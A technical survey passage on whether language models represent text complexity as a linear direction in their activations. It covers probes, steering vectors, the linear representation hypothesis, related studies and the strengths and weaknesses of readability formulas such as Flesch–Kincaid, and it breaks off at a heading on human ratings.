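# Text complexity as a direction in language model activations

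## What it means for reading level to be a direction in a model

Text complexity is how demanding a text's vocabulary, sentence structure and ideas are. Schools and publishers usually express it as a reading level, on a scale of school grades or language proficiency. Readability is how easily a given group of readers can understand a text, and it falls as complexity rises. Part of a text's complexity is linguistic, meaning that it comes from the wording. "The doctor gave her something for the pain" and "The physician prescribed an analgesic to alleviate her discomfort" mean nearly the same thing but differ in linguistic complexity. The rest is conceptual and comes from the ideas, so a proof in set theory is harder to understand than a bus timetable, however simply the proof is worded.

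A large language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models and can explain a tax form to a lawyer or to a ten-year-old, so the models' computation must depend somehow on how complex a text is or should be. One proposal, borrowed from research on other properties of text, is that a model represents complexity as a direction. Under this proposal, the model's internal states are points in a space, and a line through that space has simple texts towards one end and complex texts towards the other. The direction is distinct from content only if the same line orders texts by complexity whether they are about tax, football or kidney disease. Only linguistic complexity can fully meet this condition, because conceptual complexity is part of what a text is about.

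### From text to activations

A model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for most of their experiments in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. This model has 26 layers, and each activation contains 2,304 numbers. An activation is therefore a vector, which one can picture as a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

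The layers revise by adding. Each has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the token's own vector. If h₀ is the vector a token starts with, and r₁, r₂ and so on are what the successive parts contribute, then after k contributions the activation is

h = h₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream, so they usually look there for information about a text and intervene there to change the model's behavior.

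A model produces one activation vector per token at each layer, but a study needs one vector per text. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the activation at the last token, where the model has processed the whole text. Other studies average the activations over all tokens.

### Scoring, predicting and steering

The dot product of two vectors is found by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. When one vector is an activation and the other is a direction, meaning a vector of length one, the dot product is the projection of the activation onto that direction. This is the activation's score along the direction.

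Suppose activations had only three numbers. Simple texts average m₀ = (1, 0, 2) and complex texts average m₁ = (3, 1, 2). Subtracting one average from the other gives the difference-in-means vector:

v = m₁ − m₀ = (2, 1, 0)

The difference between the two averages, (2, 1, 0), has length √5, or about 2.24. Dividing it by that length gives the direction u = (0.894, 0.447, 0). If a new text's activation is (2, 2, 1), its projection onto u is 0.894 × 2 + 0.447 × 2 + 0 × 1, or about 2.68. The simple average scores 0.89 and the complex average 3.13, so the new text lies four-fifths of the way from simple to complex. The third number doesn't affect the score, although the new text differs from both averages there. A text at (2, 2, 50) would also score 2.68, even if it resembled nothing in either group.

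A linear probe reaches a score by another route. It predicts the complexity y of a text as

ŷ = w · h + b

and the researcher picks the weights w and the constant b that make the squared errors on a set of labelled texts as small as possible. Most add a penalty on large weights, because there are often more numbers in an activation than texts to learn from. For two classes, such as simple and complex, the same sum feeds a classifier.

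The weights w also define a direction, but it usually differs from v. In the example, suppose the three numbers vary independently within each group, with variances of 4, 1 and 1. The weights that best separate the groups are the gaps divided by the variances, which gives (2/4, 1/1, 0) = (0.5, 1, 0). The first number has the largest gap but is also the noisiest, so the probe gives more weight to the second, and w is at an angle of about 37 degrees to v. When the numbers are correlated, w = S⁻¹v, where S is the covariance within the groups. Sadeghi and Becker built a series of directions running from a regularised form of this probe to the plain difference in means. In all three models they tried, the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was different from the one that best changed it.

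Steering uses a vector to change what the model does. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces activations at a chosen layer by

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, the average simple text lands exactly on the average complex one. With α = 0.5, the new text moves from (2, 2, 1) to (3, 2.5, 1) and its score rises to 3.80. A value of α means little outside the model it comes from, since the scale of activations differs enormously: Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance within groups of about 0.01 per number in a LLaMA model and of 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. They therefore scale what they add to the length of the activation.

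Adding v raises the score by simple arithmetic, but the output may not become more complex, because the later layers come in between. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on Columbia University's computer science site, explains that an added vector does not simply carry through to the output, even though the residual stream is a sum. Each later contribution r depends non-linearly on the vector that its layer receives, so adding v at one layer changes every contribution after it in ways no simple formula predicts. Additive steering does often work, but the evidence for this has to come from experiments because it does not follow from the architecture.

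### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis, loosely stated, is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives an exact definition based on counterfactual pairs.

A concept, for Park and colleagues, is any factor that can change while everything else stays the same, such as the language of a word or whether it refers to a man or a woman. A counterfactual pair consists of two outputs, Y(0) and Y(1), that differ only in the concept: "king" and "queen", or "man" and "woman". At its last step a model holds a vector λ(x) for the context x and a vector γ(y) for every possible next word y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). The concept has a linear representation among the words if a single vector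 γ̄ exists such that

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) is a positive multiple of γ̄

for every pair. "Queen" minus "king" must then point the same way as "woman" minus "man", though it may be longer or shorter. A parallel definition covers contexts. "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England" make different words likely as far as gender goes and leave unrelated concepts alone, and the differences between all such contexts must be positive multiples of one vector λ̄.

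Two theorems connect these definitions to practice. The first shows that the word vector γ̄ acts as a probe. Given that the next word is either "king" or "queen", the log-odds of "queen" grow in proportion to λ(x) · γ̄. The second shows that the context vector λ̄ acts as a steering vector. Adding it raises the probability of the target concept and leaves concepts that can vary independently of it unchanged. The two vectors become the same if the ordinary dot product is replaced by an inner product under which independently variable concepts are orthogonal. Under this theory, the same representation can therefore be used to read, shift and steer a concept.

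Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For all but one (going from a thing to one of its parts), the counterfactual pairs lined up with a common direction much better than random word pairs did. One of the concepts, the change from frequent to infrequent words, is close to text complexity. They estimated its direction from 32 pairs of synonyms such as "bad" and "terrible". Under the ordinary dot product, this direction overlapped with those of many concepts that should be unrelated to it, but the overlaps were much smaller under the inner product they proposed. Rare words are only one part of complexity, but measuring complexity with ordinary projections may similarly pick up unrelated concepts.

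The theorems carry over to the reading level of a passage only to a limited extent. They cover concepts that have two values and are settled by a single output word, whereas complexity comes in degrees and belongs to a whole passage. They also apply only to the model's last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The counterpart of "king" and "queen" would be a content-matched pair, two texts that convey the same content at different levels of complexity. Such pairs are hard to write because rewording a text easily changes its length, its tone and some of its meaning.

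Lee and colleagues also argue that the hypothesis cannot be true or false in general. A testable version specifies a model, a place inside it, a feature, a body of texts and an acceptable error. The claim that language models represent reading level as a direction is too vague to refute, but one could test whether a linear probe on layer 15 of a particular model predicts the school grade of news articles to within one grade.

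### Three claims that need separate evidence

Outside the conditions of the theorems, "complexity is a direction" breaks up into claims that may hold or fail separately.

- The prediction claim: for texts that played no part in fitting the probe, w · h + b comes close to their measured complexity.
- The shift claim: across content-matched pairs, the activation of the complex version minus that of the simple version is roughly the same vector v each time.
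- The steering claim: adding αv while the model generates text makes that text more complex.

Computing a difference-in-means vector supports none of them. Any two groups of texts have averages, and one can always subtract.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, give a formal reason to distinguish probes from shifts. Both are stored as lists of numbers, but they behave differently when the coordinates change. If the first number of every activation in the example is multiplied by ten, the shift v goes from (2, 1, 0) to (20, 1, 0), while the weights of the best probe go from (0.5, 1, 0) to (0.05, 1, 0), even though the texts are the same. Yao and colleagues conclude that evidence for one kind of object is not automatically evidence for the other.

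A probe can predict complexity even if the shift from simple to complex text differs between pairs. For example, if one content-matched pair shifts by (2, 1, 3) and another by (2, 1, −3), the average shift is (2, 1, 0). Both complex versions score 2.24 higher along this average than their simple versions, so a probe gets both pairs right, even though the shifts are opposite in the third coordinate. A probe can also succeed by using something that accompanies complexity. Park and colleagues describe a case where French texts are disproportionately about men, so a probe for French would also pick up gender. Similarly, if the complex texts in a collection are mostly about medicine, a probe for complexity may largely detect medical content.

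A constant shift between the simple and complex versions of texts does not guarantee that the level of a single text can be predicted. If every pair shifts by exactly (2, 1, 0), but topic moves the activations by tens of units in all directions, the simple version of a text on kidney disease may score far above the complex version of a text on football. One can still tell the two versions of the same text apart by comparing them, but no choice of weights can be used to determine the level of a text on its own.

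Neither of them shows that the direction can steer the model. Lee and colleagues distinguish how a representation forms from whether the model uses it, since a property can be present in the activations even when later layers don't use it to produce the output. Galeone and colleagues found an extreme case in which a difference-in-means direction perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, but adding it made Gemma fabricate more answers instead of fewer. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) likewise attributes weak steering to probes that rely on directions with little effect on later computation.

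Steering can also work when the other two claims are false. A vector that pushes a model towards the style of a court judgment will raise the complexity of almost anything it writes. But the shift in activations between a simple and a complex version of a recipe may not resemble that vector, and if ordinary texts hardly vary along it, projecting them onto it will not predict their complexity. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that in 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering moved the model towards correct answers that its output layer could not recover from its intermediate activations. In five of those ten, a trained non-linear probe could not recover them either.

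### Text read and text about to be written

"The complexity of the text" can also mean either the complexity of the prompt or that of the reply the model is about to write. If a user pastes in a dense insurance contract and asks for a summary that a child could follow, the prompt is complex but the reply should be simple. The activation at the last token of the prompt could carry information about both. To find out, a researcher can train two probes on that activation, one to predict the complexity of the prompt and one to predict the complexity of the reply.

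In ordinary prose, complex paragraphs usually follow other complex paragraphs. We therefore can't tell whether a probe trained on books or news articles has found the complexity of the text so far or of the text that comes next. Distinguishing them requires prompts in which the two differ, such as the insurance request.

Before a model writes a reply, its activations can contain information about the reply's broad properties, though they do not seem to contain its wording. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), linear probes that tried to predict the token eight places ahead in general text did no better than a guess from overall token frequencies. But *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) predicted a reply's length and five other attributes from activations on the prompt alone. Complexity was not one of the six. The probes were also small non-linear networks, so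 the result does not show whether any of these attributes is a direction. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to follow length instructions, separates a reply's eventual length from its length so far. Information on the length so far appears from layer 2 onwards, and information on the eventual length mainly from around layer 10. If complexity behaves similarly, the best layer for measuring the complexity of the text so far may be a poor one for predicting the complexity of the finished reply, and vice versa.

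Steering experiments usually compute v from passages that the model reads and then add it while the model writes, without discussing this change. This works for some properties. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, averaged activations over short stories to obtain vectors for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and these vectors also steered what the model wrote. But it may not always work. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) studies sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into many separate features. It finds that the features that best match a concept in the input are relatively poor at producing it in the output. So if a vector built from graded reading passages fails to change a model's prose, the model may still represent the complexity of what it reads along that direction.

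The distinction between the complexity of text the model has read and text it has yet to write also becomes less clear within a reply. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text it reads for the next one, and a complex opening sentence makes a complex second sentence more likely, whatever produced the first. A probe applied halfway through an answer therefore partly measures words already written. The cleanest place to measure the complexity of upcoming text is the end of the prompt, before the reply begins.

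## What findings on other properties lead one to expect

Researchers have found directions for many properties similar to text complexity. Their results make it very likely that a linear probe can predict reading level. They give weaker support to the idea that the simple and complex versions of any text differ by one fixed vector, or that adding such a vector changes the level at which a model writes.

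### Sentiment, places and dates

Sentiment was one of the first properties that researchers examined closely. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods, including a difference in means and a linear probe, to find a sentiment direction from template sentences about movies. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. Removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on real movie reviews. The methods gave different results in Pythia 1.4B, where Tigges and colleagues swapped the scores of positive and negative reviews along a direction. The swap reversed 53.5% of the model's answers when they had trained the direction to affect the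 output, but only 17.4% when it was a difference in means.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether linear probes could predict numerical quantities from activations. They gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures and trained the probes on the activation at the last token of each name. For the largest model, the probes explained 91% of the variance in latitude and longitude and 84% of the variance in year of death. Small non-linear networks did hardly better, at 93% and 84%.

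Gurnee and Tegmark also pointed out how such a probe can mislead. If a model has only a yes-or-no feature for each country, a probe can multiply each feature by the country's latitude, add up the results and predict latitude well, although the model has no scale running from south to north. To test for this, they left whole countries out of training. The probes' error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 on a measure where random guessing gives 0.5, so they became less accurate but still did much better than chance. A probe for reading level could mislead in the same way if a model had separate features for children's stories, news reports and contracts, and the probe weighted each by its typical grade.

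In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with. Averaging these vectors over a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, without using a language model. Llama-2 did better mostly because it assigned places to the right country and people to the right century. Among places in the same country, the 7B model's predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than predicting the average. Word embeddings should come even closer to matching language models on reading level, since vocabulary is part of what complexity means. A graded property also need not lie on a straight line. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model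 Embeddings* (2026) reports that text embeddings carry information about location but appear to represent longitude non-linearly.

Recent work on sentiment comes closer to what a study of complexity would need, because it uses texts matched for content. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o describe 221 everyday events in four tones and for four audiences, once with a good outcome and once with a bad one. This gave 3,536 texts. They subtracted the activation of each negative text from that of its positive counterpart. When averaged over events not used to estimate the shared direction, the differences pointed almost exactly along it, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975 in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. In a typical pair, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference.

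Both figures can be true because averaging shrinks whatever the pairs do not share. If the shared part of a difference has length 1 and the rest has length 2, the shared direction accounts for 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of the squared length, and the difference has a cosine of about 0.45 with it. Averaging 100 pairs whose remainders are independent shrinks the remainder to about 0.2 and raises the cosine to 0.98. In Du and colleagues' data, the remainder was partly systematic and depended on tone and audience, including whether the text addressed specialists or children. A difference-in-means vector for complexity may likewise be very stable across samples of texts and still describe any single pair poorly.

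### Difficulty, cognitive level and essay quality

Recent studies have trained probes for three properties that, like reading level, vary by degree and apply to a whole text: the difficulty of a maths problem, the kind of thinking a question requires and the quality of an essay.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tested 60 models on three sets of problems. For the AMC, a series of American maths competitions, and Codeforces, a site for programming contests, the difficulty labels came from people's results. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they came from the success rates of language models. The best probes' rankings of held-out problems correlated with the labels at 0.88 for AMC, 0.81 for Codeforces and 0.58 for GSM8K. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent difficulty for humans better than difficulty for other models. But the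 sets also differ in content and probably in how widely their difficulty varies, and either difference could produce the same gap.

The probes worked almost as well on small models as on large ones. Correlations for AMC ranged from 0.82 in a model with half a billion parameters to 0.88 in one with 70 billion. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a scaling law in which the gap to a perfect correlation shrinks as N^−0.045, where N is the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in parameters closes only about a tenth of the gap. The smallest models can solve few of these problems, so the probes may largely rely on topics, notation and wording that are typical of hard problems. Lugoloobi and Russell did not compare the probes with a classifier that receives only the text, or test a probe trained on one set of problems on another set.

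The researchers also steered Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B with the probe's weights while it solved problems. Pushing towards "easy" raised its accuracy, shortened its answers and led to more Python code, while pushing towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy and lengthened the answers. In their printed example, though, the unsteered model repeats one word until it runs out of space, so part of the gain may come from breaking such loops. Steering changed how the model approached the problems but not how hard they were. Similarly, a vector for prompt complexity could change a reply's length or manner without changing its reading level.

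A problem can be very difficult even if its statement has a low reading level. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one sentence that a schoolchild can read, but mathematicians needed more than three centuries to prove it.

Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to plan lessons and exams, sorts tasks into six levels: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, collected 1,128 questions already labeled by level, 188 for each. Some were computer science students' queries and others came from a set of educational multiple-choice questions. At each layer of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a linear classifier to predict a question's level from the last-token activation. Accuracy reached about 90%, against 16.7% for guessing, by layer 2 in Qwen, layer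 4 in Llama and in a DeepSeek model derived from Llama, and layer 11 in Gemma.

This study did include text-only baselines. A classifier given only weighted word counts reached 73%, and one given sentence embeddings reached 62%. Question length did not differ significantly between levels (p = 0.053). The word-count classifier achieved about three-quarters of the probes' improvement over chance, probably because verbs such as "define", "compare" and "design" indicate the level. The other quarter may come from the level itself or from word order, which word counts ignore.

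The classifier treats the levels as six unordered categories, yet it mostly confused adjacent ones, such as Analyze and Evaluate. The main exception was confusion between Apply and Create, which Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute to commands common in both. The text-only baselines made more scattered errors. This pattern suggests that the activations represent the levels roughly in order, though human raters also confuse adjacent levels, and noise in the labels could produce some of the pattern. The classifier also has separate weights for each level, so it cannot show whether the levels lie along one line.

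The training and test questions came from the same two sources, so it is unknown whether these probes transfer to new kinds of question. If certain levels came mainly from one source, a probe could score well partly by distinguishing students' queries from multiple-choice items. The steering test is also weak. In one model, Raimondi and Gabbrielli added the average activation for Create minus the average for a lower level. The probe's predicted level rose by 1 to 1.5 on average, but adding this difference almost guarantees such a rise. The only evidence from the generated text is a few examples, in which steering at layer 5 made the text somewhat more analytical and steering at layer 20 reduced it to repeated words.

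Cognitive level also differs from reading level. "Define heteroscedasticity" requires only recall but contains a rare technical term, while "Make up a new ending for the story" is easy to read even though it belongs to the highest cognitive level.

Only the research on essay quality tested probes on a new kind of text. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used student essays on eight assignments, with human scores for overall quality and for traits such as organization and word choice. In six models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, they fitted a linear probe to the output of every attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer's attention part. They trained each probe on seven assignments and tested it on the eighth. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the human scores averaged 0.654 for the best model, Qwen3 8B, and 0.622 for the smallest.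 Six earlier systems built for essay scoring reached 0.543 to 0.597. Chi and colleagues picked the best head by its score on the test essays, which inflates the result, and they acknowledge that the comparison does not show their method to be better.

The result also depended on asking the model for a judgement. The input normally contained the assignment, the essay and an instruction to evaluate it. With the essay alone, agreement in Llama-2 7B fell from 0.652 to 0.527, below the weakest earlier system. If reading level behaves similarly, a probe may do well when the model is asked "How hard is this text?" and much worse when it is given only the text.

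Non-linear probes scored lower than linear ones, at 0.554 in Qwen3 8B. A non-linear network can closely imitate a linear probe, so the lower score suggests overfitting or poor training and does not by itself show that quality is represented linearly. The direction for a given trait varied between assignments, less for language use (average cosine similarities above 0.7) than for traits that depend more on the assignment, such as content.

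Quality and complexity are likely to be correlated in these data, because the better student writers probably also use rarer words and longer sentences. The two can still differ, since a clear essay in plain words can score higher than a convoluted one.

### Whether the architecture forces properties into directions

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that linear probes succeed because transformers are built with parts that can only read activations linearly. One such part is the output matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for every possible next word. Another is the pair of matrices through which attention copies information from one token to another.

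Let h(c) be the activation in context c. Saurez and colleagues call a property f communicable if different contexts can share a value of it and there is a vector w such that

w · h(c) = g(f(c))

for every context c, where g turns the property's value into a number. If two contexts c₁ and c₂ have the same value, then w · h(c₁) = w · h(c₂), and therefore w · (h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0. The two activations can differ only at right angles to w. From this they conclude that everything in the activation that bears on f lies in a subspace that is the same for all contexts.

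The definition requires a vector w that gives the right value in every context. Such a vector is a perfect linear probe, so the theorem shows what follows if complexity is linearly readable, not whether it is. The theorem also does not guarantee a single direction. For a property with K values, Saurez and colleagues derive a limit of K − 1 dimensions, which is one for a yes-or-no property but eleven for twelve school grades.

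Complexity doesn't have to be linearly readable for a model to write at a chosen level. The model must give some words higher probability than others at the output, but which words depends on the topic. In a complex text on kidney disease, "renal" must get higher probability than "kidney", and in one on tax, "levy" must get higher probability than "charge". The output matrix could read these differences from different directions.

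Saurez and colleagues tested their account on a small transformer that learned division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. When they replaced the linear output matrix with a non-linear network, the model reached about 95% accuracy, but in some runs a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. A model can therefore work without a linear representation when a non-linear network reads its activations. This fits their account of the output matrix, but it also limits the argument, because every layer of an ordinary transformer already has a non-linear feed-forward network that reads the activations.

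*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* objects to architectural arguments of this type. The residual stream is linear only in the sense that it is a sum in which every contribution has a weight of 1. A network without a residual stream is linear in the same sense, with a weight of 1 on the latest layer and 0 on the others, so this kind of linearity explains nothing particular about transformers. Later layers respond non-linearly, partly because of normalisation, which rescales activations in each layer. The model's predictions are log-linear in the activation only at the last layer.

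Like the theorems of Park and colleagues, the theorem of Saurez and colleagues provides some evidence about the output and much less about the middle layers. Saurez and colleagues exclude properties that the model uses only to decide which tokens attend to which, and they do not explain when a subspace reduces to a single direction. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* suggests that adding vectors often works anyway because residual connections may make it easier for a model to learn functions that build on addition.

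Saurez and colleagues report better results for topics than for style, which linguistic complexity more closely resembles. They used the activation of a class name as a direction, without any training, and checked whether it picked out texts that belong to the class but do not name it. The best attention head in Llama 3 8B assigned 84% of texts to the right one of six animal groups, but only 63% of literary quotes to the right one of six authors.

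### The role of vector length

Normalisation also affects how one should measure complexity. It divides each activation by its overall size, so the next attention or feed-forward part receives the same input from h and from 2h, but the projection onto u is twice as large for 2h. In the earlier example, doubling the activation (2, 2, 1) raises its score from 2.68 to 5.37, far above the complex average of 3.13, without changing its direction. If complex texts tend to have longer activation vectors, projections will partly measure vector length.

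The length of an activation vector may carry some information about sentence structure. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) altered activations in the middle layers of Pythia 410M, either rotating them without changing their length or rescaling them without changing their direction, and moved them the same distance in both cases. At a distance of 1, when typical activations are 15 to 25 long, rotation raised the model's prediction loss by 0.368 and rescaling by only 0.009. But rescaling did more harm when the model chose between sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". At a distance of 5, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 69.1% with rescaling and to 87.9% with rotation. Words nested more deeply in the grammatical structure of a sentence also had slightly longer vectors.

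Nested clauses help make a text complex, so the length of an activation could hold some information about complexity. The correlation between length and nesting was only 0.142, which accounts for 2% of the variance. The role of length also depends on the model. At small distances, rescaling activations in TinyLlama damaged prediction about five times as much as rotating them, the reverse of the result in Pythia. TinyLlama uses a simpler form of normalisation that is also standard in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Vardhan and Teja rotated activations in random directions, so their experiment does not show what would happen along a complexity direction. Researchers can test the role of length in complexity by scaling every activation to length one before projecting it, then checking whether the scores still follow reading level.

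### How likely a complexity direction is

A linear probe can almost certainly (perhaps 95%) predict reading level for new texts similar to those it was trained on. Probes have succeeded with related properties in models as small as half a billion parameters, and simple word statistics already predict reading level fairly well. For the same reason, success would be only weak evidence that a model represents complexity as such. If a probe would succeed 99% of the time when the model represents complexity, and 90% of the time when it has only separate features for vocabulary, genre and topic, success multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, which raises a probability of 50% to 52%.

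The sentiment results suggest that, for content-matched pairs, the average difference will probably be stable from one set of texts to another (around 80% likely). They also suggest that this average is unlikely to account for most of the difference within a typical pair (perhaps 20% likely).

Steering is harder to predict. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tested difference-in-means vectors for about two dozen simple contrasts with one-word answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector for continents raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77, while vectors for odd and even numbers typically changed it by less than 0.01. In the largest Pythia model, 9 of 23 concepts were steerable. High probe accuracy did not predict success. A probe was over 93% accurate in every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. Broad qualities of writing may be easier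 to steer than such facts. When Du and colleagues added tone vectors to a Llama model, the steered text was judged the better match for the target tone in 92.8% of blind comparisons. There seems to be about a 70% chance that adding a complexity vector changes the reading level of a model's prose, and a lower chance that it does so without changing the content.

These figures are rough judgements and may be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish a failed search for a direction and often report only the best layer or attention head from a successful one.

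Complexity also combines more distinct features than most of the properties that researchers have tested. Its parts can vary separately, as in a contract that uses short, common words in very long sentences, or a list of chemicals that has rare words and hardly any grammar. A model could represent vocabulary and sentence structure separately, and a probe would then combine them in the proportions that best predict the labels, much as a latitude probe can combine features for individual countries. But rare words and long sentences occur together in most writing, so a model could equally have learned one direction for both. We can't tell which is true from success with sentiment or essay quality, because the answer depends on how a model represents the parts of complexity in relation to each other.

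## Choosing a measure of text complexity

A probe for text complexity learns from labels, so a researcher must first decide how to score each text. The measures range from formulas that count syllables to ratings by teachers, ordinary readers and language models. They often rank the same texts differently, so two studies of "complexity" may measure different properties.

### What the formulas count

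The best-known measure is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Kincaid and colleagues derived these weights in 1975 by testing 531 US Navy personnel on 18 passages from training manuals (Tanprasert and Kauchak, 2021, *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*). Word processors, medical writers and researchers have since applied the formula to many other kinds of English text.

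Joining two short sentences with "and" can raise a text's Flesch-Kincaid score by about three grades without changing its meaning. The text "The sun is a big ball of hot gas. It gives us light." has 13 one-syllable words in two sentences, so its grade is 0.39 × 6.5 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59, or about −1.3. If "and" replaces the first full stop, the text has 14 one-syllable words in one sentence, and its grade is 0.39 × 14 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59, or about 1.7.

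Three other common formulas use similar counts:

- Dale–Chall = 0.1579 × percentage of unfamiliar words + 0.0496 × words per sentence. A word is unfamiliar if it is missing from a list of words that fourth-grade pupils know. The usual version adds 3.6365 when more than 5% of the words are unfamiliar.
- SMOG = 3.1291 + 1.043 × √(30 × words of three or more syllables ÷ sentences).
- Coleman–Liau = 0.0588 × letters per 100 words − 0.296 × sentences per 100 words − 15.8.

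They react very differently to the added "and":

| Formula | Two sentences | Joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Flesch–Kincaid | −1.3 | 1.7 |
| Coleman–Liau | −3.2 | −0.7 |
| Dale–Chall | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| SMOG | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Dale–Chall has its own scale, and SMOG is meant for samples of 30 sentences, so only the changes in score are comparable here. The SMOG score doesn't change because neither version has a long word. The Dale–Chall score hardly changes because the formula gives sentence length little weight. Ten extra words per sentence add 3.9 grades on Flesch–Kincaid but only 0.5 points on Dale–Chall. A probe trained on Dale–Chall scores will therefore mostly track vocabulary, while one trained on Flesch–Kincaid grades may track punctuation as much as vocabulary.

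### Where the formulas fail

Tanprasert and Kauchak showed that a system can easily lower its grade without simplifying its text. They deliberately damaged the output of five programs that simplify news articles. Putting a full stop at a random place in every sentence cut one program's average grade from 5.02 to 1.42. Also replacing the longest word of each sentence with "the" cut it to 0.16. Random full stops in only a tenth of the sentences were enough to give this program the best grade of the five. A steering vector that makes a model write shorter sentences, or merely break them up, would also lower the grade and so appear to simplify the text.

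Even without such tricks, the formulas poorly predict whether people find a simplified sentence simple. Cardon and Doğruöz (2025), in *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification*, compared eight formulas and 1,066 other linguistic features with crowdworkers' ratings of 600 simplified sentences. No feature correlated with rated simplicity at more than 0.22, and none of the formulas was among the ten best predictors. Some features better predicted whether a sentence had kept its meaning, largely because programs that cut more words lost more of the message. All 600 sentences had been simplified, so they probably differ much less in complexity than a children's story and a contract do, and a narrow range lowers any correlation. But a steering experiment also compares versions of similar texts, so these weak correlations are a reason to be especially cautious about using the formulas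 there.

Genre is another source of error. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) computed the average Flesch–Kincaid grade of ten collections of science summaries. Abstracts of computer science papers, written for experts, averaged 11.5, the second most readable of the ten, while science news for the general public averaged 15.0. Llama 3.3 70B rated the same abstracts the least readable of the ten. In one pair of examples, a children's article about wind power had a grade of 16.5 and a medical abstract about bile acid in the blood had a grade of 10.0. The abstract was full of abbreviations such as "GCDC", which are short but mean nothing to a layperson.

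Part of the reason is that informational texts repeat the name of their subject. If a 100-word passage uses "electricity" ten times instead of a one-syllable word, it has 40 extra syllables and its grade rises by 4.7. But the last nine uses don't make the passage any harder for a child who learned the word at its first appearance. Fiction with a lot of dialogue gets a lower grade because people speak in short sentences, even when the reader has to work out what they mean.

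### Where they work

The formulas do better on ordinary prose that covers a wide range of levels. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) tested the Flesch–Kincaid grade on articles rewritten for learners of English at three levels. The average grade separated the levels well, rising from 8.40 for the elementary versions to 10.10 for the intermediate and 11.19 for the advanced ones. The formula separates single articles poorly, because grades within each level had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 1.9. If grades are roughly normally distributed, a random advanced article scores higher than a random elementary one about 87% of the time, but higher than a random intermediate one only about 67% of the time.

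Fuentes and Mueller measure the complexity of language models' replies by averaging the Flesch–Kincaid and Dale–Chall scores. Flesch–Kincaid contributes almost three-quarters of the difference in this average between the elementary and advanced articles, because Dale–Chall rose by only 1.0. The average therefore doesn't weight sentence length and vocabulary evenly.

*Context-Aware Document Simplification* (2023) uses the Flesch–Kincaid grade to evaluate simplified documents, citing a finding by Scialom and colleagues that it has the highest correlation with human judgements. That finding is hard to reconcile with Cardon and Doğruöz, or with Cachola and colleagues, who found a correlation of only 0.16 between the grade and people's ratings of 60 science summaries. Differences in the texts studied probably explain much of the disagreement. Cachola and colleagues limit their criticism to plain-language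 summaries and leave out school materials, for which most of the formulas were made.

### Human ratings and proficiency levels

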